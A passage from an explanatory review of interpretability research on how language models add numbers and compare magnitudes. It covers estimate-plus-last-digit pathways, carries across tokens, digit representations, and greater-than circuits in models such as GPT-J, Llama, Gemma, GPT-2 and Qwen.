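|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −4.9 | 6 | 1.1 | 1.7% |
| 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 94 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4% |
| 95 | −0.9 | 6 | 5.1 | 95.2% |
| 96 | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.1% |
| 105 | −16.9 | 6 | −10.9 | almost 0 |

The rough estimate alone would give 95 a probability of 7% and rank 92 first. The last digit alone would give 95 a probability of 5%, the same as every other number that ends in 5. The estimate and the last digit together give 95 a probability of 95%.

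The estimate doesn't have to peak at the correct answer. It gives 92 a score 0.9 points higher than the correct answer, 95, but the score for the last digit easily outweighs that difference.

### How the estimate replaces the carry

A person who forgets to carry the 1 in 36+59 writes 85. In the example above, 85 and 95 get the same boost for their last digit, so only the rough estimate separates them. If the estimate peaks at *m*, the difference between the two logits is

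*z*(95) − *z*(85) = 2(*m* − 90)

With the peak at 92, the difference is 4 points, or odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of 95. If the peak moves to 89, the difference becomes −2, and the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of 85. This shift of three changes the answer by ten but leaves the last digit right. A stronger ones-digit pathway wouldn't help, because it would raise 85 and 95 equally. Similarly, a peak above 100 would favour 105 over 95, so the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum.

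A sum's last digit and an estimate of the sum together determine the answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. The operands' tens digits alone don't give a close enough estimate. They are the same in 30+55 and 36+59, and both answers end in 5, but one is 85 and the other is 95. Rounding each operand to the nearest ten isn't enough either, because it turns 36+59 into 40+60, and 100 is exactly halfway between 95 and 105. If the estimate of each operand is off by less than 2.5, the estimate of the sum is always close enough. This may be why Claude 3.5 Haiku has features as specific as "about 36 plus about 60" in addition to "about 40 plus about 50".

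A model could also get the carry from the last digits. The lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9 differs from the one for 0 plus 5, so the feature for 6 plus 9 contains the information that the digits add up to more than 9. But Ameisen and colleagues' published diagram for Haiku shows no step that uses the feature this way.

GPT-J's final logits resemble the combination in the example. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the logits for the possible answers, from 0 to 198, peak at intervals of ten on top of a general downward slope, which favors smaller numbers. In the example, a slope of 0.1 points per number would reduce the lead of 95 over 85 from 4 points to 3 and increase its lead over 105. This fits GPT-J's errors, which are more often 10 too low than 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark also use the slope to explain why the model makes more mistakes with larger operands.

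It also fits their failure to find signs of a lost carry. If the model has no separate carrying step, an estimate that is too low causes the same kind of error whether the sum needs a carry (36+59) or not (31+54).

### Combination before the final sum

The invented example adds all the partial results in one final sum, but real models combine some of them earlier. In Haiku, for example, the lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9 directly makes numbers ending in 5 more likely and also helps activate the later feature for sums ending in 95.

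A later feature like this can give two pathways a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the "ends in 95" feature fires only when both pathways are active, and then adds another 3 points to the logit of 95. This would multiply the odds of 95 by about 20. Removing either pathway would remove both its own contribution and these 3 points.

Researchers can measure how much of a component's effect is direct. Activation patching measures the total effect, because all later components respond to the change. In a variant called path patching, the change reaches only the output, which gives the component's direct effect on the logits. If the total effect is large and the direct effect is small, the component works mainly through later ones.

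In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 affect the output mostly through later components. From layer 19 on, more of the MLPs' effect on the output is direct. Of the 4,587 neurons they studied, about 700 account for 80% of the direct effect, and 84% of those 700 are in layer 19 or later.

When GPT-J adds numbers, 20 of its 448 attention heads reproduce 84% of the effect of all of them. Eleven of the 20 bring information about the operands to the last position. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the sum that earlier MLPs have produced and write it to the logits. The remaining four do some of both, and are the only heads that might help to calculate the sum.

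Many of the components that add to GPT-J's final logits read the same intermediate result, so if that result is inaccurate, they will tend to promote the same wrong number. Ten late neurons promoting the same answer are weaker evidence for it when they rely on a shared result than when they use different information, but softmax treats their contributions the same way in both cases.

### Summing, switching and backups

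A model can have "several mechanisms" for addition in three senses. It may sum their contributions on every problem, use different ones for different problems, or have backups that can replace one another.

Removing one component at a time can miss a backup. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore combined two kinds of patching. In noising, they ran the model on the original prompt and replaced part of its activity with activity from an altered prompt. In denoising, they ran the altered prompt and restored part of the original activity. The results depend on how two components work together:

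| How the components work together | Noising one | Noising both | Denoising one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their contributions add up | Some loss | Greater loss | Some recovery |
| Either one is enough | Almost no loss | Full loss | Full recovery |
| Both are necessary | Full loss | Full loss | Almost no recovery |

Chen and colleagues used noising and denoising to sort the connections in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They classified a connection as jointly necessary with others if only noising revealed it, as a backup if only denoising revealed it, and as additive if both did. They then checked the classes by removing one or two connections to the same component, and the effects matched the predictions. Additive connections contributed the most to the output. Backups mostly carried the same kind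 of information, while jointly necessary connections carried different kinds.

The classes are reliable only if the noising and denoising searches keep about the same number of connections. Otherwise, an additive connection can end up in the wrong class. None of the tasks involved adding numbers.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of test. In the invented example for 36+59, removing either pathway reduces the probability of the answer 95 from 95% to 7% or less, so both pathways look necessary when judged by probability or accuracy. But their contributions to the logits add together, and an experiment would have to measure logits to show this.

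For two-number addition, the evidence mostly suggests that models sum their partial results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit features of either operand, Haiku answered 98 or 91, so its estimate of the size was still contributing to the answer. In Llama-3-8B, removing one group of heuristic neurons reduced accuracy moderately, and removing several matching groups at once reduced it much more. Summing would produce this pattern, but partial backups would produce a similar one. For this reason, Chughtai and colleagues exclude identical copies from their definition of additivity. For example, two neurons that both promote 150 to 180 make the model more confident in that range without narrowing it down.

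The units that contribute vary from problem to problem. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active for 36+59, and the one for 7 plus 8 is active for 37+58. But if the model combines an estimate with a last digit on every problem, it is still using the same overall method. A stronger form of switching would be, for example, adding three numbers in an order that depends on the numbers.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, looked for differences of this kind in GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned it to add three numbers from 1 to 10, *X*+*Y*+*Z*, until it solved the task perfectly. They then considered whether each layer still held the three numbers separately, had already added two of them, or held the total.

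To test whether a layer held *X*+*Y*, the researchers searched for a 256-dimensional part of the residual stream that could represent this value. They then replaced that part with the same part from another sum. For example, they could run 4+2+8 and insert the part from 3+5+7. If the part represents *X*+*Y*, the swap changes the value from 6 to 8, and the model should answer 16 instead of 14. Each hypothesis was scored by the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer.

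The three numbers were separate up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In most of the layers between, each hypothesis about a partial sum correctly predicted the results of some swaps but not others. The hypothesis for *X*+*Y* did better than those for the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine *X* with *Y* before it reaches *Z*.

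Pîslar and colleagues then allowed different hypotheses for different inputs. At layer 7, they assigned as many of the 1,000 possible sums as they could to hypotheses that met a required score, and made no claim about the rest. A combination of hypotheses covered more sums than any single one when the required score was between 90% and 100%, but not at 80%. On true-or-false expressions, one combination covered 88% of inputs with a perfect score, while each hypothesis in it alone covered less than half.

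This is only weak evidence for switching. A combination can keep every input that its best member fits and add any that the others happen to fit, so it will usually cover more even if the model has only one method. The model might also add the numbers in the same order every time but finish the first step in an earlier layer for some inputs. Stronger evidence would be a rule that predicts the order from the numbers, such as "*X*+*Y* first when *X* is at most 3", and also holds for sums that the researchers did not use to find it.

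### Reading the right answer from a wrong one

If a model combines good partial results badly, the right answer might still be recoverable from its internal activity. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this on three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B, which has a separate token for each digit and writes the hundreds digit first. Out of 319,972 sums with answers below 1,000, the model got 3,329 wrong, or about 1%. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these, the tens digit in 66% and the ones digit in 16%. Like GPT-J, Gemma usually gets the last digit right when it gets the size of the answer wrong.

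The researchers trained probes on the residual stream at the "=" token, using 800 sums. Gemma got the hundreds digit wrong in about half of them. In the last layers, the probes identified the true hundreds digit more than 90% of the time, about as often as they identified the digit Gemma would write. They must therefore have found the true digit in roughly 80% or more of the sums Gemma got wrong. A small probe that reads the digit as an angle on a circle did about as well as much larger probes, but one that reads it as a position on a straight line failed.

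A probe trained to read the sum from the model's activity could instead find the operands there and add them itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the operands at layer 5. These probes identified each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum were not reliable until much later layers, so they were probably not doing the whole addition.

But the probes may still have done the last step of the calculation themselves. Sun and colleagues think the model contains partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes learn to refine. In the invented example with the estimate at 89, the model would answer 85 with a probability of 83% and 95 with a probability of 11%. A probe trained on many sums could learn that such estimates are too low and report 95, even if no part of the model had selected 95.

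The findings are therefore consistent with Gemma combining its partial results incorrectly, but they don't establish it. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they could correct Gemma's answers by changing only how heavily it weights its existing partial results, without supplying any information about the true sum. The probing results also extend to another model, Phi-3, and to subtraction.

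Sun and colleagues also used the probes to detect errors. One method compares the probe for Gemma's answer with the probe for the true answer and flags a mistake when they disagree. Most of their detectors were right more than 90% of the time on plain sums. Without further training, they were right about 85% of the time on the steps of word problems that require only addition.

Even when a probe can read the right digit, Gemma rarely produces it on a second attempt. The best detector correctly flagged 178 wrong steps in word problems. When told that a step looked suspicious and asked to redo the calculation, Gemma corrected at most 21 of them (11.8%). The detector also flagged 22 correct steps by mistake, and Gemma left all of these unchanged with most versions of the message.

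## What changes when numbers span several digits or tokens?

Most of the mechanisms described so far produce the whole answer as a single token. Llama 3 can do this for answers up to 999, but a longer answer takes two or more tokens, each with its own forward pass. Other models split numbers further. Mistral and Gemma use one token per digit. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), so do Qwen models and early versions of Llama, while newer versions of Llama and recent open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

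Splitting an answer across several tokens changes what the model must compute in each pass. The addition method taught in school starts with the rightmost digits, where the carries come from, but a language model writes the leading digit first.

### Adding 147 and 255 from left to right

With the school method, the sum works out as follows:

| Column | Sum of the digits | Carry from the right | Total | Digit in the answer |
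|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Ones | 7 + 5 = 12 | none | 12 | 2 |

A person fills in this table from the bottom. A model with one token per digit has to start at the top:

1. In the first pass, it has to write 4. The hundreds digits add up to only 3, so it must foresee a carry from the tens. But the tens add up to 9, which produces a carry only if the ones do too. The first digit therefore depends on all six digits of the operands.
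2. In the second pass, the 4 is part of the input. Because 1 + 2 is only 3, the 4 implies that the tens column overflowed, so its total must be 10 and the next digit is 0.
3. In the third pass, 7 + 5 gives 12, and the model writes 2.

The first digit is the hardest to get right. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that nearly every wrong answer from Gemma 2 2B had the wrong hundreds digit.

A model that writes "402" as one token can use the last digit to correct an estimate of 399. If it has to choose the first digit separately, it can't make this correction, and the estimate of 399 would lead it to write 3.

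### Reading digits and writing digits

Tokenization affects both how a model reads numbers and how it writes them. To separate these effects, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers on three-digit addition. Some read the operands as single digits but wrote the answer as one token, and others did the reverse. Models with the same output format learned in similar ways, whatever their input format, and those that wrote single digits learned faster and more reliably. Final accuracy depended less clearly on output format. The best versions of both mixed models reached about 99%, compared with 100% for models that used single digits throughout and 85% for those that used whole numbers throughout.

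In this experiment the models wrote the ones digit first, so they never needed a carry from digits they had not yet written. At the "=" token, probes could read only the ones digit in the models that wrote one digit at a time, but all three digits in the models that wrote the whole number at once.

When the researchers switched to the normal order, later digits became partly readable in advance. In the model that read whole numbers and wrote digits, probe accuracy rose from 12% to 69% for the second digit and from 18% to 56% for the third. In the model that also read digits, it rose much less, from 11% to 29% for the second and from 10% to 13% for the third. Training directly rewards only the first digit at that position, so the model presumably works on the others because the first one depends on them.

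### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models predict carries with a simple rule that considers only the next column to the right. For 147+293, the tens add up to 13, so a carry into the hundreds is certain. For 147+255, the tens add up to 9 and carry only if the ones do, so the rule leaves the hundreds digit as a guess between 3 and 4.

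When two numbers are added, 9 is the only digit sum that leaves the carry uncertain until the carry from the right is known. With four numbers, the carry from the ones can be as large as 3, so any tens sum that ends in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the carry uncertain. In 186+261+198+256, for example, the tens add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the ones.

To predict accuracy, the researchers treated every possible tens sum as equally common and assumed that the rule guesses right half the time. For two operands, this gives (18 + 0.5) / 19, or 97.4%. But a sum of 9 is more common than a sum of 0 or 18. With random digits, it occurs one time in ten, so the rule should be right only 95% of the time. The table compares both predictions with how often two models wrote the correct first digit after seeing one solved example:

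| Operands | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 90% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 83.9% | 70.8% |

The rule predicts the general decline, but Gemma does better than predicted with random digits, and Mistral does worse with four or more operands. The researchers acknowledge that both models do far worse than the rule predicts when they add many numbers without an example in the prompt.

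A more direct test used sets of 100 two-number sums. In two of the sets, the tens digits add up to 9, either with a carry from the ones (246+155=401) or without one (256+142=398). Mistral got the first digit right in 77% of the sums with a carry and 71% of those without, and Gemma in 81% and 86%. Both models scored at least 99% on the other sets, so the errors occur where the rule predicts them.

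However, a rule that considers only the next column can't tell these two sets apart. Its scores on the two sets would add up to about 100% however it guessed. For example, if it always guessed a carry, it would get the first set right and the second wrong. Mistral's scores add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must use some information about the ones column. Probes identified the final ones digit less than 24% of the time while the models were writing the hundreds digit, but at that point the models only need to know whether the ones column reaches 10.

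Llama-3-8B got every sum in both sets right because it can write each answer as one token. Baeumel and colleagues then gave it six-digit numbers, where a carry can cross from one token to another. In 111,382+111,634=223,016, the model has to write 223 before 016. Whether the last digit of 223 is 2 or 3 depends on a carry that starts two columns to the right and passes through a column that adds up to 9. Llama's accuracy on this digit dropped sharply for such sums, but not when the neighbouring column added up to 10 or more without an incoming carry.

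A token's place value also depends on the length of the number. *IGC* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 123456 becomes 123 and 456. The token 123 stands for 1,230 in the first number and 123,000 in the second. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 99.7% of three-digit additions but only 93% to 96% of those with four to six digits.

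### An exact column and an approximate carry

*The Shape of Addition* offers an explanation for why models do better than guessing on the hard cases. In this account, a model has an exact value for the column it is writing and a noisy estimate of everything to the right of it. The researchers call the second quantity the carry potential:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

where *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147+255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1, but an estimate only slightly too low would make it 0. For 147+293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, which leaves much more room for error.

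The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. The errors were consistent with random noise in Φ with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would miss the carry in 147+255 about a third of the time.

With the same noise, the carry would be right in about 69% of random sums like 246+155 and 76% of those like 256+142. These rates are close to Mistral's 77% and 71%, and below Gemma's. The comparison is rough because the noise level comes from another model and a harder task.

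In Qwen's last layer, probes could read both the column sum (without its tens digit) and the carry. Qwen got 86.3% of digits right. Combining the probe's column sum with the true carry gave 96.0%, while combining the true column sum with the probe's carry gave 90.5%, so the carry was less accurate than the column sum. The researchers also pushed the last layer's activity toward a higher or lower carry, which changed the digit. Smaller pushes were enough for sums near a threshold, as the account predicts. These experiments don't show how earlier layers compute the estimate.

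### A circle for each digit

Errors in longer sums often affect only one digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama-3-8B to add seven numbers whose total was below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit.

Levy and Geva suspected that models store each digit separately, on its own circle with ten positions. They trained a probe for each digit place to find the digit's position. For 375, the tens probe should give the position of 7, which is 252°. They used numbers up to 2,000 and kept 200 for testing. Averaged over layers from the third on, the probes read every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%, and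 a probe that used a single circle for the whole number was correct less than 1% of the time.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit from 7 to 2, for example, should change the answer to 325. The model gave the exact intended number 10% of the time for the tens digit and 15% for the hundreds and units digits, whereas a random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time. About half of the answers were close to the target. The circles therefore have some effect on the answer, but the model evidently also has other information about the number.

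The probes can't distinguish digit circles from the longer waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. On a circle with period 100, the numbers ending in 70 to 79 lie between 252° and 284.4°. If a probe rotates the circle back by 16.2°, every number lies closest to the position of its own tens digit, so a good probe could read the tens digit from a period-100 wave. The two accounts predict different errors. Noise in a period-100 wave would mostly affect numbers next to a boundary between tens digits, such as 370 and 379, while with a separate circle for each digit, 375 would be just as likely to be misread.

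### Changing one digit of the answer

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate circuits that compute the ones, tens and hundreds digits. They used three-digit additions and subtractions without carries or borrowing, and scored each MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguished the digit pairs in one column. A neuron scores highly for the ones column if it responds similarly to 157+431 and 237+361, which both have 7+1 in that column, but differently to other digit pairs.

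The researchers then took the activity of one group of neurons from another sum. In 347+231=578, they replaced the activity of the ones neurons with their activity in 261+512=773. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer in additions:

| Model | Ones digit | Tens digit | Hundreds digit |
|---|---|---|---|
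| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The intended answer also gained far more probability than the other mixtures of the two sums, so the three groups of neurons have different effects. But the separation is imperfect. Swapping the ones neurons in Llama-3-8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and the answer in which the tens digit also changed gained 11. About 30 points went to numbers that no mixture of the two sums' digits would produce.

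These digit circuits are also very large. On average, 60% of the neurons in a Llama-3-8B layer belong to one of them. Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% of the neurons to preserve most of the model's performance, so many neurons in the digit circuits probably respond to a digit without contributing much to that performance.

A further experiment tested whether the ones neurons also signal a carry. The researchers again started from 347+231=578, but replaced the ones neurons' activity with that from 347+415=762, where 7 and 5 make 12. If these neurons signalled the carry, the answer should become 582. Llama-3-8B instead shifted mainly to answers such as 572, in which only the last digit changes. The tens digit therefore doesn't seem to get its carry from the ones circuit. But the search for these neurons used only sums without carries, so it could easily have missed neurons that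 signal one.

The result is also some evidence against the simplest version of the two-pathway account. If Llama only combined a rough estimate near 578 with a last digit of 2, it should prefer 582 (4 away) to 572 (6 away). With random digits, the answer with a carry would be nearer as often as the answer without. Llama's strong preference for answers without a carry suggests that something in the model fixes the tens digit more firmly than a rough estimate would.

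Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time, and its circuits are arranged differently. At the "=" token, its hundreds circuit covers 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer after information about the operands reaches that token. Its tens circuit is large only in layers 28 to 31, and it has no ones circuit. This fits a model that computes the digit it is about to write and briefly processes the next one.

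### When carries and digits become readable

If Llama followed the school method inside a single pass, the carries should appear before the final digits. Yan trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and describes four stages:

| Stage | What becomes readable | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Whether the problem has the form *a*+*b*, *b*+*a* or *a*+*a* | By about 14 |
| Calculation | The carries and the sum | About 14 to 19 |
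| Digits | The separate digits of the sum | High and stable after about 28 |
| Output | The correct token, under the logit lens | First ranked top in layers 23 to 31 |

This order resembles a step-by-step calculation, but probes show only what information is present, as Yan acknowledges. The carries and the sum become readable at almost the same depth, so the carries may be a by-product of the addition.

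It is also doubtful that the digits appear late. The probes for the sum had to choose among ten consecutive values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit, so that digit was readable around layer 19 in these sums. The digit probes had only 1,000 examples, compared with 4,000 for each of these ranges, which could explain part of the delay.

### Shortcuts between symbols

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a rival to the bag of heuristics, which Nikankin and colleagues described the same month. Deng and colleagues argued that models learn links between symbols rather than compute with quantities, starting with the links that predict an output digit from the fewest input digits.

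The researchers measure a shortcut by hiding some of the input digits (setting them to zero) and counting how often the remaining ones give the right output digit. Applied to the first digit of a three-digit sum with random digits, this gives:

| Digits used | First digit correct |
|---|---|
| Hundreds only | 50.5% |
| Hundreds and tens | 95.5% |
| All | 100% |

The second row is essentially the one-digit lookahead without the guessing. A rule like this is right so often that a model would gain little from learning the full dependence on the ones column.

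The researchers' evidence comes mostly from multiplication. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits, using spaces to make each digit a separate token. The first and last digits of the answer were right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10% for the longer problems. The account predicts this pattern because the middle digits depend on the most input digits.

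Deng and colleagues also changed the addition rule that the models had to learn. The models learned *a*+*b*+15 about as easily as *a*+*b*, but when they had to learn only the last digit of the sum, accuracy rose by 26 points in Gemma and 14 in Llama. The researchers conclude that difficulty depends on how varied the possible answers are.

But the last digit would probably also be easiest for a model that computed with quantities, since it takes the fewest operations. The errors in Qwen3-4B are harder to explain with symbols alone, because they depend on how close a continuous quantity is to a threshold. Symbolic shortcuts may still describe the exact part of the calculation well. The lookup-table feature for 6 plus 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one such shortcut.

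### Separate columns, but no chain of carries

Llama's digit circuits partly separate the columns, as the school method does, but nobody has found a chain of carries connecting them. The circuits look more like additional parallel pathways, each able to use information about both whole operands. Yan's probes don't rule out a chain within layers 14 to 19. To trace one, researchers would have to change a carry there and check whether only the next digit changes.

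Transformers can learn explicit carries. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained on multiplication represented the carry for each digit of the answer at a separator token placed before that digit. The paper argues that the training data of large language models never forced them to learn a systematic carry.

When a model writes one digit at a time, it calculates in sequence from left to right, the reverse of the school method. At each digit, it seems to combine an exact result for the column with an approximate carry, much as Haiku combines an exact last digit with an estimate of the total. This part of the one-token account probably extends to longer numbers, but the accuracy doesn't, because an estimate close enough to help identify a whole answer may be too rough to determine its first digit.

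The waves may not appear with every tokenizer either. On six-digit addition, Fu and colleagues found that a model learned waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 when its tokens held up to three digits, but learned none when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. Llama's one-token mechanisms may therefore depend on having only a thousand number tokens, each of which appears often enough in training for the model to learn how it relates to the others.

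## How do models decide which of two numbers is larger?

A model can compare two numbers using estimates instead of exact values. For 36 and 59, estimates that are each off by as much as 11 still give the right order. The allowed error shrinks as the numbers get closer, so for 58 and 59 each estimate has to be within 0.5. Adding 36 and 59 requires estimates that are each off by less than about 2.5, even if another pathway supplies the last digit. A separate last digit helps little with comparison, because it decides the order only when the other digits are equal. For example, 29 is less than 36 even though 9 is more than 6.

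### Completing a span of years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the 12-layer model GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model reads 1732 as two tokens, 17 and 32, so the next token should be a number above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of the later years exceeded that of the other years by 81.7 percentage points on average.

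To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, changing the last two digits of the start year to 01 along one path at a time. A component that normally makes years after 32 more likely then does the same for years after 01, so the model makes more mistakes. With this method, they identified seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11.

The heads attend to the 32 and copy it to the last position, which raises the logit of 32, a wrong answer. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of all the years after 32, while the MLP in layer 11 mostly raises those of the first 50 or so, which limits the predicted length of the war. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mainly through the later MLPs. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the later years still led by 72.7 points. When the inputs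 were swapped, the lead was −36.6 points, so the model preferred impossible end years.

As in addition, attention brings the number to the last position and the late MLPs do the calculation. The work is again spread over many neurons. If the start year is *y*, neuron *i* changes the logit of each possible end year *n* by

*Hᵢ*(*y*) × *wᵢ*(*n*)

where *Hᵢ*(*y*) is the neuron's activity and *wᵢ*(*n*) is the effect of its fixed output vector on *n*. The start year can make this effect stronger or weaker but can't change its shape. A neuron that raises every year from 33 up is therefore right for a start year of 32 and wrong for one of 60, when it still raises 40 and 50.

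Several neurons together can make the cutoff depend on the start year. As an invented example, suppose that one neuron fires for start years of 20 or more and makes all years up to 20 less likely, and that two others do the same at 40 and 60. For a start year of 45, the first two fire, so the years up to 40 become less likely. The years 41 to 45 should too, but they don't. More neurons would make the cutoff more exact. Hanna and colleagues found a similar result in layer 10. None of its 3,072 neurons computed "greater than" alone, but the ten most important ones did so roughly when added together, and including more of them sharpened the cutoff.

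The years also lie in order in the vectors that the heads pass to the MLPs, but the researchers could not show that the model uses this order to compare them. Removing the dimensions that show the order hardly affected the model. Erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output reduced the lead of the later years only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. Much of the researchers' evidence would also fit a model that stores a list of later years for each start year.

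Besides sentences about wars, the circuit also handles price ranges, such as "from $1732 to $17", and events that "started in" one year and "ended in" another. However, GPT-2 small also uses it for "from the year 732 BC to the year 7", where the second number should be smaller, and predicts a larger one. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model repeats 32 instead. The model seems to have learned which contexts a larger number tends to follow, and it wrongly applies this rule to sentences that look similar. The circuit has since become a standard test case, including for studies of how circuits form during training.

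### The same task in transcoder features

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies Anthropic's method to this task. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They took the features that contributed most to the ten likeliest answers, then measured which years each feature promotes for every start year from the same century. Some of the clearest examples are:

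| Start years for which it is active | Years it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Above about 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Close to 11 |
| Below 27 | Small numbers, including years before the start year |
| Odd years | Even years |
| Mostly years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 |

The first feature is broader than the neurons in the original study. It promotes 62 even when the war starts in 1790, so other features have to rule that answer out. The feature for 11 is much narrower and looks like an entry in a lookup table. Goodfire notes the resemblance to the features for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

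The parity feature and another feature that promotes multiples of 5 have no clear counterparts in the original study. Being even or a multiple of 5 doesn't make a year later than 1711. These features may reflect which end years are common in text, or a more general tendency. The parity feature is also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast as much as it represents even numbers.

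The two descriptions may differ because of how the units were chosen, rather than because of the model itself. Hanna and colleagues chose neurons that mattered across many start years, which favours units with a broad role. Goodfire chose features from a single prompt, which favours units specific to 11. Goodfire suggests that similar narrow features exist for other years, and selecting features over many prompts might bring the two accounts closer. The feature labels are also uncertain, because the texts that activate a feature sometimes don't match its measured effects. For instance, the feature that promotes years only after a start in 1711 is also active in texts with many other numbers.

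### Putting two numbers on one plane

In the sentence about the war, the model sees only one number and has to produce the other. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how a model compares two numbers when it sees both. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model that reads one digit at a time, to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

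The model first works out whether the first or second number is larger, then retrieves the number in that position. To test this, the researchers ran the model on 99 and 61, then copied part of its activity into a run on 12 and 61. The model would have been expected to answer 99 if the copied activity contained the larger number itself, but it answered 12. The copied activity had indicated that the first number was larger, and the model then looked up the first number in the new prompt.

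The comparison takes place in layers 13 to 15:

1. By layer 13, the vector at each number contains a direction along which the numbers lie in order of size.
2. In layer 14, attention head 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. It writes this size along a new direction, almost at right angles to the one for the second number.
3. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions. Some compare the numbers within a certain range, and others only indicate which range the numbers are in.
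4. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. Their activity is positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is, over the whole range of two-digit numbers.
5. These neurons write to a single direction in the residual stream, which has in effect two values, one for each answer.

After the second step, the relevant part of the vector is

**x** = **v**₁ *f*₁(*a*) + **v**₂ *f*₂(*b*)

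where *a* and *b* are the two numbers, **v**₁ and **v**₂ are the two directions, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ rise with the size of the number. Each pair of numbers is thus a point on a plane. The separate directions are essential. If the model wrote both sizes along the same direction in the same way, only their total would remain, and it could not tell 70 and 30 from 30 and 70.

On this plane, a straight line separates the pairs with a larger first number from the others. A single unit could therefore make the comparison, for example by firing when *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) is above zero. The parallelogram constraint on exact sums doesn't apply to a one-sided condition like "larger than". Qwen nevertheless uses two stages. Hindupur and colleagues attribute this to its neurons multiplying two values, which limits each neuron to a region of the plane. The resulting local comparisons resemble the range heuristics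 in arithmetic.

### How much one direction can control

To test these steps, the researchers changed one number so that the other became the larger, then copied a small part of the original activity into the new run. The table shows how often this moved the answer to the intended position, over 400 pairs of runs:

| Copied activity | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
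| The whole vector at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| Direction for the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| The plane with both numbers, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| The whole vector at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| One direction for the result, layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

The plane is the most convincing case. It has only two of the vector's 3,584 dimensions but is almost as effective as the whole vector. Holding the 12 comparison neurons at their old values substantially weakened the plane's effect, which is evidence that the plane influences the next steps of the computation.

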